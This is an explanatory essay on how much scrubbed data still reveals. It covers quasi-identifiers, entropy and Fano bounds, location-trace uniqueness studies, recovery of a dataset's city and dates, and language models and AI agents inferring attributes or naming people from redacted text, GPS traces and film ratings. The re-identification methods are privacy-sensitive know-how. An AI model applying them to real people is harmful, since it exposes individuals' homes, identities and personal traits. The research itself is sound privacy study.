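# Scrubbing training data and what capable models can still infer

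## What scrubbing is and how a removed fact can survive it

Scrubbing is the removal or alteration of content in data before a machine-learning model trains on it or reads it. Holders of medical records were deleting patients' names long before language models existed. Developers of language models now do something similar with their training text to keep out private details, copyrighted work or instructions for causing harm. A model cannot repeat exact words it never received, but other parts of the data may imply the facts those words expressed, and a capable model may be able to work them out. Researchers disagree about how much protection scrubbing gives against a capable model, partly over how much information a deletion leaves behind and partly over who can use it.

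### Kinds of scrubbing and kinds of identifier

In an invented forum post, a nurse called Anna Lindqvist writes that she moved to Harwick in March 2019 and that the ferry horn still wakes her before her shift on the burns unit. Redaction deletes or masks particular words and keeps the rest, so "Harwick" becomes a blank. Coarsening replaces a precise detail with a vaguer one, so "March 2019" becomes "2019". Added noise changes a value at random, for instance by moving the date a few months earlier or later. Data filtering removes whole documents, or single tokens (the words and word fragments a language model processes), on an unwanted subject. A developer who wanted to keep burns medicine out of a model would leave out the entire post.

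The nurse's full name is a direct identifier, a detail that identifies a person by itself, as is an email address. A quasi-identifier identifies nobody alone but can single someone out in combination with others. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) estimates from summary tables of the 1990 US census that 87% of Americans were probably unique on just their five-digit postcode, sex and full date of birth. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, two sexes, five postcodes and a hundred years of birthdays make 365,000 possible combinations, but the voter list had only 54,805 people. Most combinations were therefore empty, and an occupied one usually held one person.

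The exact figure is open to doubt. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000, but could not explain the difference from Sweeney's figure without more detail on her method. Either way, it is a majority. In Golle's analysis, coarsening the full date of birth to the year cuts the unique share from 63% to 0.2%. But people who are not unique may still be poorly hidden. Given county, sex and full date of birth, only about 15% of Americans are unique, yet about 44% belong to a group of five or fewer.

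Being unique in a dataset does not by itself attach a name to anyone. For that Sweeney needed auxiliary information, meaning whatever the party drawing the inference already knows from elsewhere. It cost twenty dollars. The Cambridge voter list came on two diskettes and gave each voter's name and address along with postcode, birth date and sex, while hospital data in circulation at the time often included the same three fields next to diagnoses, with the names removed. Anyone holding both could match them. Linking a scrubbed record to a named person in this way is re-identification. (Work on location data uses a related measure, unicity: the share of people whose record is the only one matching a given number of known points.)

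Attribute inference means working out a removed or unstated property, such as home town or age, from what remains, and it doesn't require a name. A reader who concludes from the ferry horn that the nurse lives in Harwick has inferred an attribute without learning who she is. But a home town is a quasi-identifier, so inferring enough attributes can lead to re-identification. When the reader is a language model, its auxiliary information includes everything it learned in earlier training, far more than a voter list contains.

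### What one may want to remove, and when inference can happen

A fact about one person, such as the nurse's home town, usually appears in a small number of documents, and the hints that survive redaction are mostly other details of that person's life. A general fact, such as how to make a particular poison, is harder to isolate because many authors may have written it down and a chemist might derive it from facts that nobody thought to remove. A whole field of knowledge is even harder to isolate. Someone who wants to remove virology has to decide which papers on cell biology or vaccine production belong to it, and they can't do that with a list of forbidden words.

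In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) make this point about machine unlearning, the field that tries to remove the effect of particular training data from a model. The most thorough method is to delete the data and train a new model from scratch. Bogen and colleagues accept that the deleted examples then have no influence on the new model, but argue that it may still produce similar content. A developer could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman, retrain, and still get pictures that resemble Spiderman, because models generalise beyond their training examples. They argue that deletion works on discrete pieces of data and cannot target patterns spread across many pieces. Their argument is conceptual, so experiments are needed to show how often deleted content comes back.

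When the inference takes place also matters. A trained model may read a scrubbed text and use the clues in it to name the missing town, which is in-context inference. A model may also learn the removed fact while training on a scrubbed corpus, from evidence spread over many documents, none of which contains the fact itself. This is out-of-context inference, and it is more worrying for anyone who filters training data because there is no single document to find and delete. Finally, a model trained on a scrubbed corpus may receive new material after its release. *UnUnlearning* (2024) calls it ununlearning when knowledge that developers removed returns through the prompt and the model then behaves as if it had known it all along. The paper concludes that even perfect unlearning would not be enough to control content, and that developers would still have to filter it when people use the model.

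The person doing the scrubbing has a different amount of control at each of these moments. Someone who redacts a single post cannot control what the model learned beforehand. A developer who filters a corpus before training a model from scratch can, at least in principle, control everything the model starts out with, but has to find the relevant evidence first, and users still decide what to paste in later.

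### Measuring what remains

Redundancy is the extent to which the remaining data still carry information about what was removed. Information theory gives a way to measure it. Let T be the removed fact, here the town. The entropy of T is the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the evidence:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where p(t) is the probability of each possible town t. The unit is the bit, and each bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities. If the nurse could live in any of 1,024 towns with equal probability, then H(T) is 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

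Now let R be the remaining text. The mutual information between T and R is the amount by which reading R reduces the uncertainty about T:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

where H(T|R) is the average uncertainty left after reading. If I(T;R) is zero, the text holds no clue to the town and the redaction is complete. If it equals H(T), the redaction has achieved nothing against a perfect guesser.

Suppose that one town in eight has a ferry. The mention of a ferry horn then provides 3 bits and cuts the 1,024 towns to 128. If one town in eight has a burns unit, that cue provides another 3 bits and leaves 16. Elsewhere in the post, the nurse complains about a street fair in the first week of October. If one town in sixteen holds a fair that week, this provides 4 more bits and leaves one town. The three cues together restore the full 10 bits, but none of them comes close to naming Harwick on its own, and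 a redactor checking the post line by line might reasonably leave them all in.

The addition works because the cues in this example are independent. Other cues overlap. For example, a primer by the digital-rights group EFF notes that a star sign carries about 3.6 bits of information about a person's identity but adds nothing once the birthday is known. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains that if cues are independent of each other once the true answer is fixed, their joint information is at most the sum of their separate contributions. Overlap between cues therefore helps the scrubber. If the cues don't meet that independence condition, their joint information can also exceed the sum, just as two halves of a key can open a lock that neither half opens alone.

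The same kind of detail can also reveal more about some people than others. EFF calculates that living in the Beverly Hills postcode 90210, which has 21,733 residents, reveals about 18 bits of information about a person's identity, while living in a Louisville postcode with 452 residents reveals almost 24. Singling out one person from everyone alive in 2007 took just under 33 bits. A rule that deletes or keeps all postcodes treats these two cases alike.

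Ordinary prose is highly redundant. Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) describes a person guessing an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and getting 89 of 129 characters right, counting spaces. Shannon estimated that English is about 75% redundant given the preceding hundred letters or so. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports tests of four language models on several kinds of text. Prediction kept improving up to roughly 10,000 characters of context on web pages and Wikipedia articles, though it seemed to level off on poetry. In the one model whose training the researchers controlled, long-range prediction developed more slowly than short-range prediction. So a clue to a blanked-out word may be several pages away, and a model may need a lot of training before it can use that clue.

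These figures are averages over every character, and most characters are easy to guess, so they don't imply that three quarters of all redactions can be undone. Shannon's guesser went wrong mainly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the thought could continue in more ways, and the name of a town is one of those places. The redundancy of English makes recovery plausible in general, but whether a particular fact can be recovered depends on the cues available for it.

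### What a guesser can and cannot do

If the cues fall short, there is a limit on how well anyone can do. Let G be the guess, and suppose the removed fact has M equally likely values. Fano's inequality is then:

P(G ≠ T) ≥ 1 − (I(T;G) + 1) / log₂ M

Scarlett and Cevher explain the idea behind it by describing how to clear up the uncertainty that remains after a guess. One can first ask whether the guess was right, which takes at most one bit. If it was wrong, one must also ask which of the other values is correct. A guesser who is rarely wrong therefore leaves little uncertainty, so a lot of remaining uncertainty means frequent errors.

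Suppose instead that the post in the 1,024-town example reveals only 4 of the 10 bits. Any guesser, however capable, will then be wrong with a probability of at least 1 − (4 + 1)/10, or one half.

Half is the minimum error rate, and the real rate depends on how the 4 bits are spread across posts. If every post narrows the field to 64 equally likely towns, the guesser is right once in 64 tries. If instead four posts in ten mention the town again in a line the redactor missed, and the other six contain no hint, the guesser is right about 40% of the time. The average leak is still 4 bits, but the guesser now knows the town with certainty for the people in those four posts.

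The guarantee also weakens when the guesser is after a less specific fact. If the towns fall into 32 counties of 32 towns each, naming the county takes only 5 bits, and the inequality gives 1 − (4 + 1)/5, which is zero. A guesser with four bits of information must still get the town wrong at least half the time, but the inequality no longer rules out always getting the county right. For yes-or-no attributes, the simple formula is useless because its right-hand side is never above zero. Under a sharper form, if half a bit of an evenly split attribute stays unknown, the guesser errs at least 11% of the time.

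Fano's inequality concerns the information in the guess, whereas a scrubber controls the information in the text. The data processing inequality connects the two. If the guess depends on the town only through the remaining text R and the guesser's prior knowledge K, then:

I(T;G) ≤ I(T;R,K)

No amount of computation can give a model information about the town that is missing from both the evidence and the model's prior knowledge, K. If 6 bits are missing from both, even a stronger future model with the same K will lack them. But how much a model can infer from the evidence depends on K. The ferry horn gives 3 bits only to someone who knows which towns have ferries, and training on more of the world's text makes a model's K more likely to include this.

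A stronger model can also use more of the information that remains after scrubbing. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with intercepted encrypted messages. An analyst with unlimited computing power could learn the enemy's plans from them, but one who cannot decrypt them would learn almost nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family 𝒱 of predictive models available to the guesser. The uncertainty left for that family, H_𝒱(T|R), is calculated by averaging −log₂ of the probability each model gives to the true answer, then taking the lowest average in the family. They prove that enlarging the family never increases this uncertainty.

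Xu and colleagues describe their measure as violating the data processing inequality, because decryption raises usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets with the same measure, argues that the inequality still holds because processing only makes existing information more usable. The dispute is mostly about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about Shannon's mutual information, which assumes a guesser with unlimited computation, and usable information is a different quantity. The difference matters for scrubbing because the information in a published text is fixed at release, while the usable part can grow with each generation of models. A test in which today's model fails to name the town measures only the usable part, and may understate even that, because training does not always find the best predictor in the family.

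There are four competing views on what to do about this. The first is that scrubbing fails because the data is redundant, so a strong model can restore what was removed from what remains. The second is that scrubbing works well enough, because a model will usually fail to combine scattered, partial cues. Advocates of adversarial anonymisation hold the third view. They believe scrubbing works only when a strong model's guesses guide repeated rewriting, until that model can no longer infer the protected attributes. The fourth is to stop trying to remove content and instead limit each record's influence on the trained model, as differential privacy does with a mathematical bound.

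## The case that scrubbing fails: evidence from location data

The best measurements supporting the view that redundancy defeats scrubbing come from location data. Phone companies and apps record where people are and when, and many share or sell these traces after deleting names and phone numbers. Critics argue that no further deletion can protect the people in such a release and still leave the data useful, because the whole pattern of places and times that makes a person stand out is also what a traffic planner or an epidemiologist needs. On the strongest version of this view, the protection also weakens over time, because the holder can't recall a published trace and outsiders keep gaining auxiliary information and better tools for using it.

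### How few points single someone out

To measure unicity, researchers draw a set number of random points, each a place and a time, from a person's trace. The person counts as unique if no other trace in the dataset contains all of those points.

The best-known result comes from *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013), which analyzed fifteen months of phone data on 1.5 million people. Each person's location was recorded by hour and carrier antenna, and four such points were enough to single out 95% of the people.

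The figure is less surprising when expressed in bits. Picking one person out of 1.5 million takes log₂ 1,500,000, or about 20.5 bits, so four independent points would need to supply about 5.1 bits each. A point supplies that much if one user in 35 shares it, since 35⁴ is roughly 1.5 million. The share of users near a particular antenna during a particular hour can easily be smaller than that, so four points can still be enough when some of their information overlaps, as it does when somebody spends every evening at home.

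An obvious remedy is to coarsen the data. De Montjoye and colleagues tried this in both space and time and found that uniqueness decays approximately as the one-tenth power of the resolution. Read as a simple proportion, this means that data c times coarser would have a unicity of

U(c) ≈ U(1) × c^(−1/10)

Making the location data ten times coarser multiplies uniqueness by 0.79, which lowers it from 95% to about 75%. Making the data a thousand times coarser still leaves uniqueness at about 48%.

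The simple proportion probably favors the critics by understating how much coarsening reduces uniqueness. Live Science's *Think You're Anonymous?* reports that about half the users remained unique, given several points, when the researchers pooled 15 towers and 15 hours. MIT News presents the two kinds of coarsening as alternatives. If one alone reduced uniqueness to a half, the decline was steeper than the proportion predicts, because coarsening by a factor of 15 should have left 72% of users unique. Still, a record that places someone only within a 15-hour window is of little use for studying commuting, and half the people in such a dataset would remain unique.

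Uniqueness also varies between places. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2015) examined 34 days of call records from 4.57 million phone users in Shenzhen, China. Four points singled out about 75% of them, and further points raised this only to about 80%. One likely reason is that many Shenzhen users left short traces. Only 37% averaged at least one call a day, compared with 80% in an earlier American dataset.

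Coarsening helped more in Shenzhen, especially against outsiders who knew little about their target. When Yin and colleagues merged antennas into squares of 2.8 kilometres, the share of people whom four points could single out fell from 75% to 40%. With eight points, it fell only from 80% to 64%. Among frequent callers, the share who could be singled out by their two most visited places, usually home and work, fell from 17% to 1%. But coarsening also quickly reduced the accuracy of estimates of traffic flows between districts, a basic input for transport planning.

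### Whether a larger dataset hides people

In 2015 Khaled El Emam, a specialist in de-identifying health data, objected that high uniqueness is characteristic of small datasets, because in a large enough one most people match someone else. Using a published study of credit-card records, he estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of roughly 20 million.

Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, measured how unicity, the share of people whom a few known times and places single out, changes with population size. They drew random samples of increasing size from three months of phone records covering a million people, with times accurate to the hour and locations to about a square kilometre. With three points, unicity fell from 98% among 100,000 people to 93% among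 a million. Among a million people, it was 98% with four points and 69% with two.

The researchers used a model to study datasets of more than a million people. It gives each simulated person ten neighbouring antennas, then draws the number of records, their times and the frequency of visits to each place from distributions measured in the real data. The model closely matched the measured decline up to a million people. For a dataset of 60 million, about the population of a large European country, it estimates that four points would single out 93% of people.

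A model checked against a million people could go wrong at sixty million, so Farzanehfar and colleagues also proved a lower bound that doesn't rely on it. The idea is that each additional person does less damage to uniqueness than the one before. Suppose a randomly chosen stranger matches someone's known points with probability q. That someone is then unique among N people with probability

(1 − q)^(N − 1)

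This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. The average of such curves over many people has the same convex shape, so it never drops below a straight line that continues its slope at a given population. With four points, the line starting at one million people falls roughly 1.3 percentage points for every additional million, reaching 73% at 20 million people and 22% at 60 million. With five points, the lower bound at 60 million is 87%.

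One extra point makes so much difference because singling someone out of a larger crowd takes little extra information. A dataset forty times the size requires only log₂ 40, or about 5.3, more bits. In the earlier calculation for 1.5 million people, one point contributed about that much.

El Emam's estimate went wrong, according to Farzanehfar and colleagues, because his method assumes that everyone in the full population is either unique or has exactly one double. A person with a double looks unique in a sample whenever the double is missing from it. If α is the share of people who are truly unique in a population of N, a sample of m people should therefore show

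U(m) = α + (1 − α)(1 − m/N)

Farzanehfar and colleagues could check this against their own data. In a sample of 200,000 people, two points singled out 86%. The sample was a fifth of the full million, so the formula is 0.86 = α + 0.8(1 − α), which gives an estimate for the full million of α = 30%. The measured figure was about 70%. The formula describes a straight line, but real unicity follows a curve that flattens out. Farzanehfar and colleagues prove that the method always returns the lowest value compatible with the sample.

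This is a convincing answer to the 1% figure, but the true level at country scale is less certain. For four points, the proof establishes a minimum of only 22%, and the rest of the 93% figure depends on the model. When Farzanehfar and colleagues varied the model's inputs in 63 ways, its estimates for 20 million people averaged 88% but went as low as 43%. Both the model and the proof also rest on the assumption that people move independently of one another. Couples and coworkers don't, but the researchers presume that this makes a negligible difference in a large dataset.

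Randomly re-pairing the times and places within each person's trace hardly changed unicity. Someone who was at the office at noon and at home at midnight might, after re-pairing, appear at home at noon. People's habits of visiting certain places and being active at certain hours were distinctive enough without the link between them.

### Recovering a city and a calendar

YJMob100K is a public dataset of the movements of 100,000 phone users in Japan over 75 days. Its publishers deleted names, replaced map coordinates with positions on a 200-by-200 grid whose real location they didn't disclose, and numbered the days from zero. An outsider who knew that a friend had been at a certain station on a certain Friday would not have known which grid position or day number to check.

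The grid still showed where people gathered, a pattern that differs between cities. Pintér (2024), in *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data*, used population density to identify the region. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2026), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, compared the traces with public population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, allowing for the possibility that the publishers had rotated or mirrored the grid. Nagoya matched almost perfectly. Mishra and colleagues then fitted the grid to the real map and reported metre-level precision for the grid's position, though the traces still give only the cell a person was in.

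The calendar dates could also be recovered. The recording could have started on about 3,300 dates, assuming it began no earlier than January 2015 and finished before the publication date in April 2024. Activity followed a weekly rhythm, which fixed the day of the week and left about 470 dates. On five days, one of them a Tuesday, people behaved as if they were off work even though it wasn't a weekend. Only one starting date, 15 September 2019, put all five on Japanese public holidays. The Tuesday was 22 October 2019, the holiday for the emperor's enthronement ceremony.

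Other events were consistent with this date. It placed day 27, when activity in residential areas was lowest, on 12 October 2019, the day Typhoon Hagibis made landfall. Surges of visitors at an exhibition centre coincided with six events there, the largest with a motor show that drew about 205,900 people.

These clues appear only when many traces are combined, so a redactor who inspected each trace separately would have found no mention of Nagoya or the typhoon. The publishers could have removed the clues only by distorting the collective pattern, and that pattern is much of the reason for releasing the data.

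Knowing the real city and dates lets outsiders connect what they know to the data. It does not make anyone more unique, since renaming every place and day would not change which users have matching records. A single point singled out about 13% of users, two points about 97%, and three or more almost everyone. Mishra and colleagues estimated each user's home and workplace from the cells visited most at night and during working hours. About 68% of users had a pair that nobody else shared, and about 88% belonged to a group of five or fewer with the same pair. Adding another frequently visited place raised the unique share to 91%, and adding two raised it to 98%.

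Sensitive places can also identify people. Among users who visited cells containing sites such as hospitals, places of worship or political venues, a user's most visited cell of this kind almost never singled them out, but the top three together singled out more than half of these users.

El Emam's objection partly holds for the two-point figure, because the dataset's 100,000 people are only part of a large city. In Farzanehfar and colleagues' data, two-point unicity fell from 86% to about 70% when the sample grew from 200,000 people to a million. Many users who are unique at two points in YJMob100K probably share those points with someone in Nagoya who isn't in the dataset. An outsider who doesn't know whether the target is in the data could therefore match the wrong person.

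For ethical reasons, Mishra and colleagues did not try to name any users. They notified the dataset's publishers and the data protection authorities, including Japan's.

### How much protection noise gives

If hiding the city and the dates was not enough, stronger scrubbing might have been. Mishra and colleagues tested three methods on the reconstructed data. The first was geo-indistinguishability, which adds random noise to each location before anyone else receives it. It adapts differential privacy to distances on a map. A method satisfies geo-indistinguishability if, for any two true locations x₁ and x₂ at a distance d from each other and any reported location y,

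Pr(y | x₁) ≤ e^(εd) × Pr(y | x₂)

The parameter ε sets the strength of the protection per unit of distance, and a smaller ε means more privacy. If ε is 0.69 per kilometre, a report can be at most twice as likely to come from one home as from another a kilometre away. For homes ten kilometres apart, the limit is about a thousand times as likely. An observer may learn roughly which part of the region someone is in, but not which street.

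However, the guarantee covers only a single report, and people go home every night. If a phone sends ten reports from the same bedroom with fresh noise each time, the limits multiply, so the limit for the two homes a kilometre apart rises from 2:1 to about 1,000:1. Mishra and colleagues found this weakness in practice. Nagoya was still the clear match when the noise was set for a radius of one kilometre, which they describe as a reasonably strong guarantee. Increasing the radius made their estimates of people's homes less accurate, but only to a limited extent.

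The second method, generalised randomised response, sometimes reports the true grid cell and otherwise picks another at random. With k cells, it reports the true one with probability

p = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

An ε of 2 or less made it much harder to link people to their homes and workplaces, but badly distorted the estimated population distribution. An ε of 6 or more made the population estimates good again, but left homes and workplaces nearly as exposed as before.

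The homes can be identified again despite the heavy noise because each phone reports from home many times. With 40,000 cells and an ε of 6, a report gives the right cell only about 1% of the time. But if a phone sends 500 reports from home, about five will give the right cell, while the other 495 scatter so widely that hardly any wrong cell comes up more than twice.

The third method scrambled the grid separately for each user to destroy the city's geography. The correlation with Nagoya's population map fell to 40%, but it was still more than ten points higher than for any other city. Estimates of homes and workplaces became much worse, but Mishra and colleagues call the scrambled data nearly unusable for most practical analyses.

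These results count against scrubbing, but they don't rule out every alternative. Two of the methods add noise to each point separately, which does little to protect a record full of repeated visits. Mishra and colleagues left out methods that generate artificial traces, and they judged one that protects whole trajectories too computationally demanding for a dataset of this size. Identifying the city as Nagoya is also weaker evidence than identifying people's homes, since a publisher could name the city without exposing any particular resident.

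### From a unique trace to a name

The main objection to unicity as a measure of risk is that a unique trace still has no name attached. Farzanehfar and colleagues compare their lower bound of 22% with the 5% risk of re-identification that a United Nations data centre accepts, but the two numbers measure different things. Unicity is the share of people an outsider could pick out if the outsider already had the right points about them.

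Those points may be hard to obtain. The calculation draws them from the dataset itself, so they always match. A neighbour may have seen someone at the station at noon, but a call record exists only if that person made or received a call at about that time. Defenders of de-identification add that few people have both the motive and the skill to attempt re-identification.

In 2007 John Krumm took two weeks of GPS traces from 172 drivers, inferred where each lived, and looked up the addresses in a free online telephone directory. He correctly named about 5% of the drivers. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, revisit his reasons for this low rate. The software that converted coordinates into addresses rarely found the right one, and the directory had no listing for 43% of the addresses that drivers gave. The traces may have been distinctive enough to identify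 more drivers, but the auxiliary information was poor. That information has improved a great deal since 2007.

Thees and colleagues repeated the exercise with language models instead of the directory lookup. They recruited 43 people in Switzerland who consented to the use of their home and work addresses, then simulated three weeks of GPS traces around those addresses. A chain of AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated each home and workplace and searched the public web for a matching person. The agents were supposed to stop if the evidence was too weak.

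The agents correctly named 18 of the 43 people, or 42%. They gave a name in 19 cases and were wrong in one, a precision of 94.7%. The researchers' own web searches had shown that 25 of the participants were identifiable, so the agents found 72% of those. In two of the cases they missed, the agents had found the right name but rejected it for lack of evidence. An attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes without human involvement. Counting the failures, each correct name cost about $5.35.

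That is far above 5%, but the two studies are not a controlled comparison. Krumm worked with real drivers, whose GPS readings often pointed to the wrong house. The Swiss traces were simulated around the correct addresses. Thees and colleagues added noise and imaginary leisure stops, but the right building might still be harder to find in real data. However, real traces also contain visits to actual clubs and restaurants, which could help an investigator.

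The participants were a convenience sample and may have been unusually easy to find. Of the 43 participants, 33 appeared by name on a company website, 32 had a LinkedIn profile, and 19 were in a public residential register. The agents could also consult an official Swiss register that shows how many dwellings a building contains. The precision is uncertain too, because it is based on only 19 names, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to almost 100%. Thees and colleagues ran each case once and did not measure how a human investigator or a simpler program would have done.

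Even with these reservations, the Swiss study weakens the argument that re-identification takes too much skilled work to be a practical threat. Its agents could often turn traces into names, but they started from coordinates precise enough to pick out a building. The study is therefore less informative about coarse data, such as the phone records in the unicity studies, which place people only near an antenna. Those studies show that coarse traces are distinctive, but an outsider with one would still need another way to find the person, such as dated posts on social media.

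### Extending the argument to training data

Critics of scrubbing believe the same reasoning applies to the data on which developers train models. Their argument has three premises:

1. Records are distinctive, so a few details are enough to tell one from all the others.
2. What remains after scrubbing is correlated with the removed content.
3. A sufficiently strong learner finds these correlations and uses them.

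If all three hold, removing content from a corpus doesn't keep it out of reach of a strong learner.

Location data supports the first premise well. The share of people who can be singled out depends on the place, the size of the dataset and how often people use their phones, but it is high in every dataset described here once an outsider knows four precise points. The premise matters less when a developer wants to remove a subject such as virology, because there is no individual to single out. In that case, the argument depends on the other two premises.

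The second premise also has good support. The missing city could be inferred from the population pattern, and people's homes from repeated visits, despite the noise. Even if a person's entire record is deleted, much of the information may remain in other people's records. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* measures this overlap with the same kind of entropy calculation used for the nurse's town. The movements of someone's social contacts could replace up to 94% of the predictability in that person's own movements, and those of strangers who turned up at the same places at similar times could replace up to 85%. These figures are upper limits on the available information, so an actual predictor might do worse. Movement may also be an unusually favourable case for the critics, since people sleep in one place, follow the same roads and share the same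 public holidays, while written records may be less regular.

These studies did not test the third premise. Mishra and colleagues knew what they were looking for, chose which public maps and calendars to compare with the traces, and wrote the programs to compare them. The Swiss agents had a trace, an instruction to find its owner, and access to web search. A model in training has no such target. Training adjusts the model to predict the next piece of data, so it would learn that the grid was Nagoya only if this improved its predictions and the training process happened to find it. To test the premise, someone would have to train a model on scrubbed traces and ordinary text about Japan, then ask it where and when the people in the traces had lived.

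## What language models infer from redacted text

Text allows a more direct test of what can be inferred from scrubbed data, because researchers can give it to a language model and ask. In one well-known example, a commuter complains online about a nasty intersection where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". The comment mentions no city, so a redactor looking for place names would leave it unchanged. But OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly named Melbourne, which is particularly associated with hook turns, in which a driver turns right from the left-hand side of the road.

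The guess works because the phrase is much more common in one city than in others. By Bayes' rule,

P(city | phrase) ∝ P(city) × P(phrase | city)

Suppose 1% of a forum's users live in Melbourne, and they are a thousand times as likely as other users to mention hook turns. If a post mentions hook turns, the odds that its writer lives in Melbourne are about ten to one (0.01 × 1,000 to 0.99 × 1), so the probability rises from 1% to 91%. As with the ferry horn in the nurse's post, the clue helps only a reader who knows what it implies. Several weaker clues together can have the same effect.

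### Guessing attributes from Reddit comments

The example comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the founding study of attribute inference by general-purpose language models. The researchers collected 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. They read the comments and recorded whatever they could work out about eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. Then they gave each profile's comments to nine models and asked for three guesses per attribute, ranked by likelihood.

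GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. Its first guesses were most accurate for sex (98%) and place of birth (93%), and least accurate for education (68%) and income (63%). Larger models generally did better. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% and the largest 66%.

Two researchers spent a week labelling the profiles, a total of 112 hours that would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed the same profiles in under half an hour for about $20, with eight requests running in parallel. Staab and colleagues estimate that the model was 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper.

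The researchers did not know the users, so they counted an answer as correct if it matched a human reader's label. Their labels are fairly reliable. When two of them labelled the same profiles, they agreed about 90% of the time, and GPT-4 matched 92.7% of the labels on which both agreed. A bigger limitation is that they scored GPT-4 only on attributes that a person could infer with reasonable confidence. Only 1,066 of a possible 4,160 attributes (520 profiles times eight attributes) qualified, even though the researchers had chosen forums where people were likely to reveal such things. The 85% therefore measures how well GPT-4 uses clues when they exist, not how much a model could learn about an average Reddit user.

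### What a commercial anonymiser left behind

Staab and colleagues next ran the comments through a commercial text-analysis tool from Microsoft. They masked every location, address, person, organisation, event, date, age, number and sum of money that the tool detected, including words such as "husband". They set the tool to mask even doubtful cases. GPT-4 then guessed again at the five attributes the tool could be expected to hide.

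Its accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, and the results for age, income and place of birth followed a similar pattern. For all five attributes together, including occupation, accuracy fell from about 81% to 54%. The effect depended heavily on how hard the human labellers had found each inference:

| Difficulty for a human reader | Labels | Correct before masking | Correct after masking |
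|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 187 | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 174 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 95 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 38 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 13 | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Masking worked best on the easiest cases, where the writer had often stated the fact outright and deleting the statement often left no other clue. In less obvious cases, the clue was usually something the tool wasn't designed to detect. Level 4 is an exception because those inferences often depended on looking up a name, such as that of a local event, and the tool masks names. The difference between the two percentages in the last row means little because it comes from a single label.

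The remaining clues were mostly dialect, turns of phrase and context. Staab and colleagues illustrate them with invented comments modelled closely on the real ones. One writer uses the particles "la" and "leh" and complains about people at hawker centres, which points to Singapore. Another sat the "matura" at 18 or 19 and then had to do "RS" before university. RS is the Swiss army's basic training, which is compulsory only for men, so the comment indicates the writer's sex as well as the country. A tool that masks place names would leave "matura" in the text.

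### Measurements since GPT-4

Staab and colleagues did not release the Reddit profiles, to protect privacy. To give other researchers a dataset they could use, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, had language models play 300 invented people who discussed everyday topics in forum threads. The result, SynthPAI, contains 7,823 comments, which human judges could barely tell from real ones. The researchers had assigned the true attributes themselves, so the scores don't depend on human guesses alone. GPT-4 got 76% right, the best of 18 models. After the same Microsoft tool masked the comments, GPT-4 could still infer location about half the time.

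Later scores on this dataset are higher. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) applied the 2023 method with the newer GPT-4o and got 88.7% right on a subset of the data. But its scoring was more lenient, accepting a correct but coarser region or an age range that contained the true age, so the better model may account for only part of the rise.

Khan and colleagues also tested real Reddit users who had displayed their age or sex next to their usernames, after removing comments that disclosed these directly. Among the 143 users whose histories all the compared methods could handle, the 2023 method with GPT-4o was right 94.8% of the time. Another method, designed to trace each inference to particular comments, typically cited only about 3% of a user's history. A model given only the cited comments could still infer the attribute 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number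 of random comments. This suggests that a few comments reveal most of the information, but scrubbers still have to find them, and the remaining comments may contain the same information.

GPT-4o is a 2024 model. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) reports uneven results for OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.2 Thinking. When the model described people from their conversations, 93% of its outputs about languages received high scores, compared with 67% for current residence and 45% for family. Each percentage may be based on only a dozen or so cases, and the task was different, so these results don't show that newer models are worse at guessing locations. The best recent evidence about stronger models comes from a harder task, naming the person.

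### From attributes to names

The classical method for linking a scrubbed record to a person comes from the Netflix Prize, a competition for which the company released customers' film ratings without their names. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that someone who knew a few of a customer's ratings, for example from a public profile on the film site IMDb, could find that customer's record. Their program compares the known ratings and dates with every record and allows for small errors. It gives more weight to obscure films because fewer people have rated them. It accepts the best match only if

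(s₁ − s₂) / σ ≥ φ

where s₁ and s₂ are the two highest similarity scores, σ is the standard deviation of all the scores, and φ is a threshold. If the best record doesn't stand out enough from the second best, the program gives no answer. The idea is the same as with location traces, where a few known points single out one record, but this version tolerates mistakes in what the outsider knows.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a few deliberately distorted ratings and only general instructions, and had them find the matching record among 1,000 Netflix customers. With just two ratings, an agent running on GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the classical program. This slightly understates the program's ability, since it scored 60.2% when the researchers set it to allow for the full range of date errors they had introduced.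 An agent running on Claude 4.5 scored 53.3%. With eight ratings, every method scored 97% or more. A general-purpose model can therefore match a specialised program at the task it was built for, at least when the pool is small.

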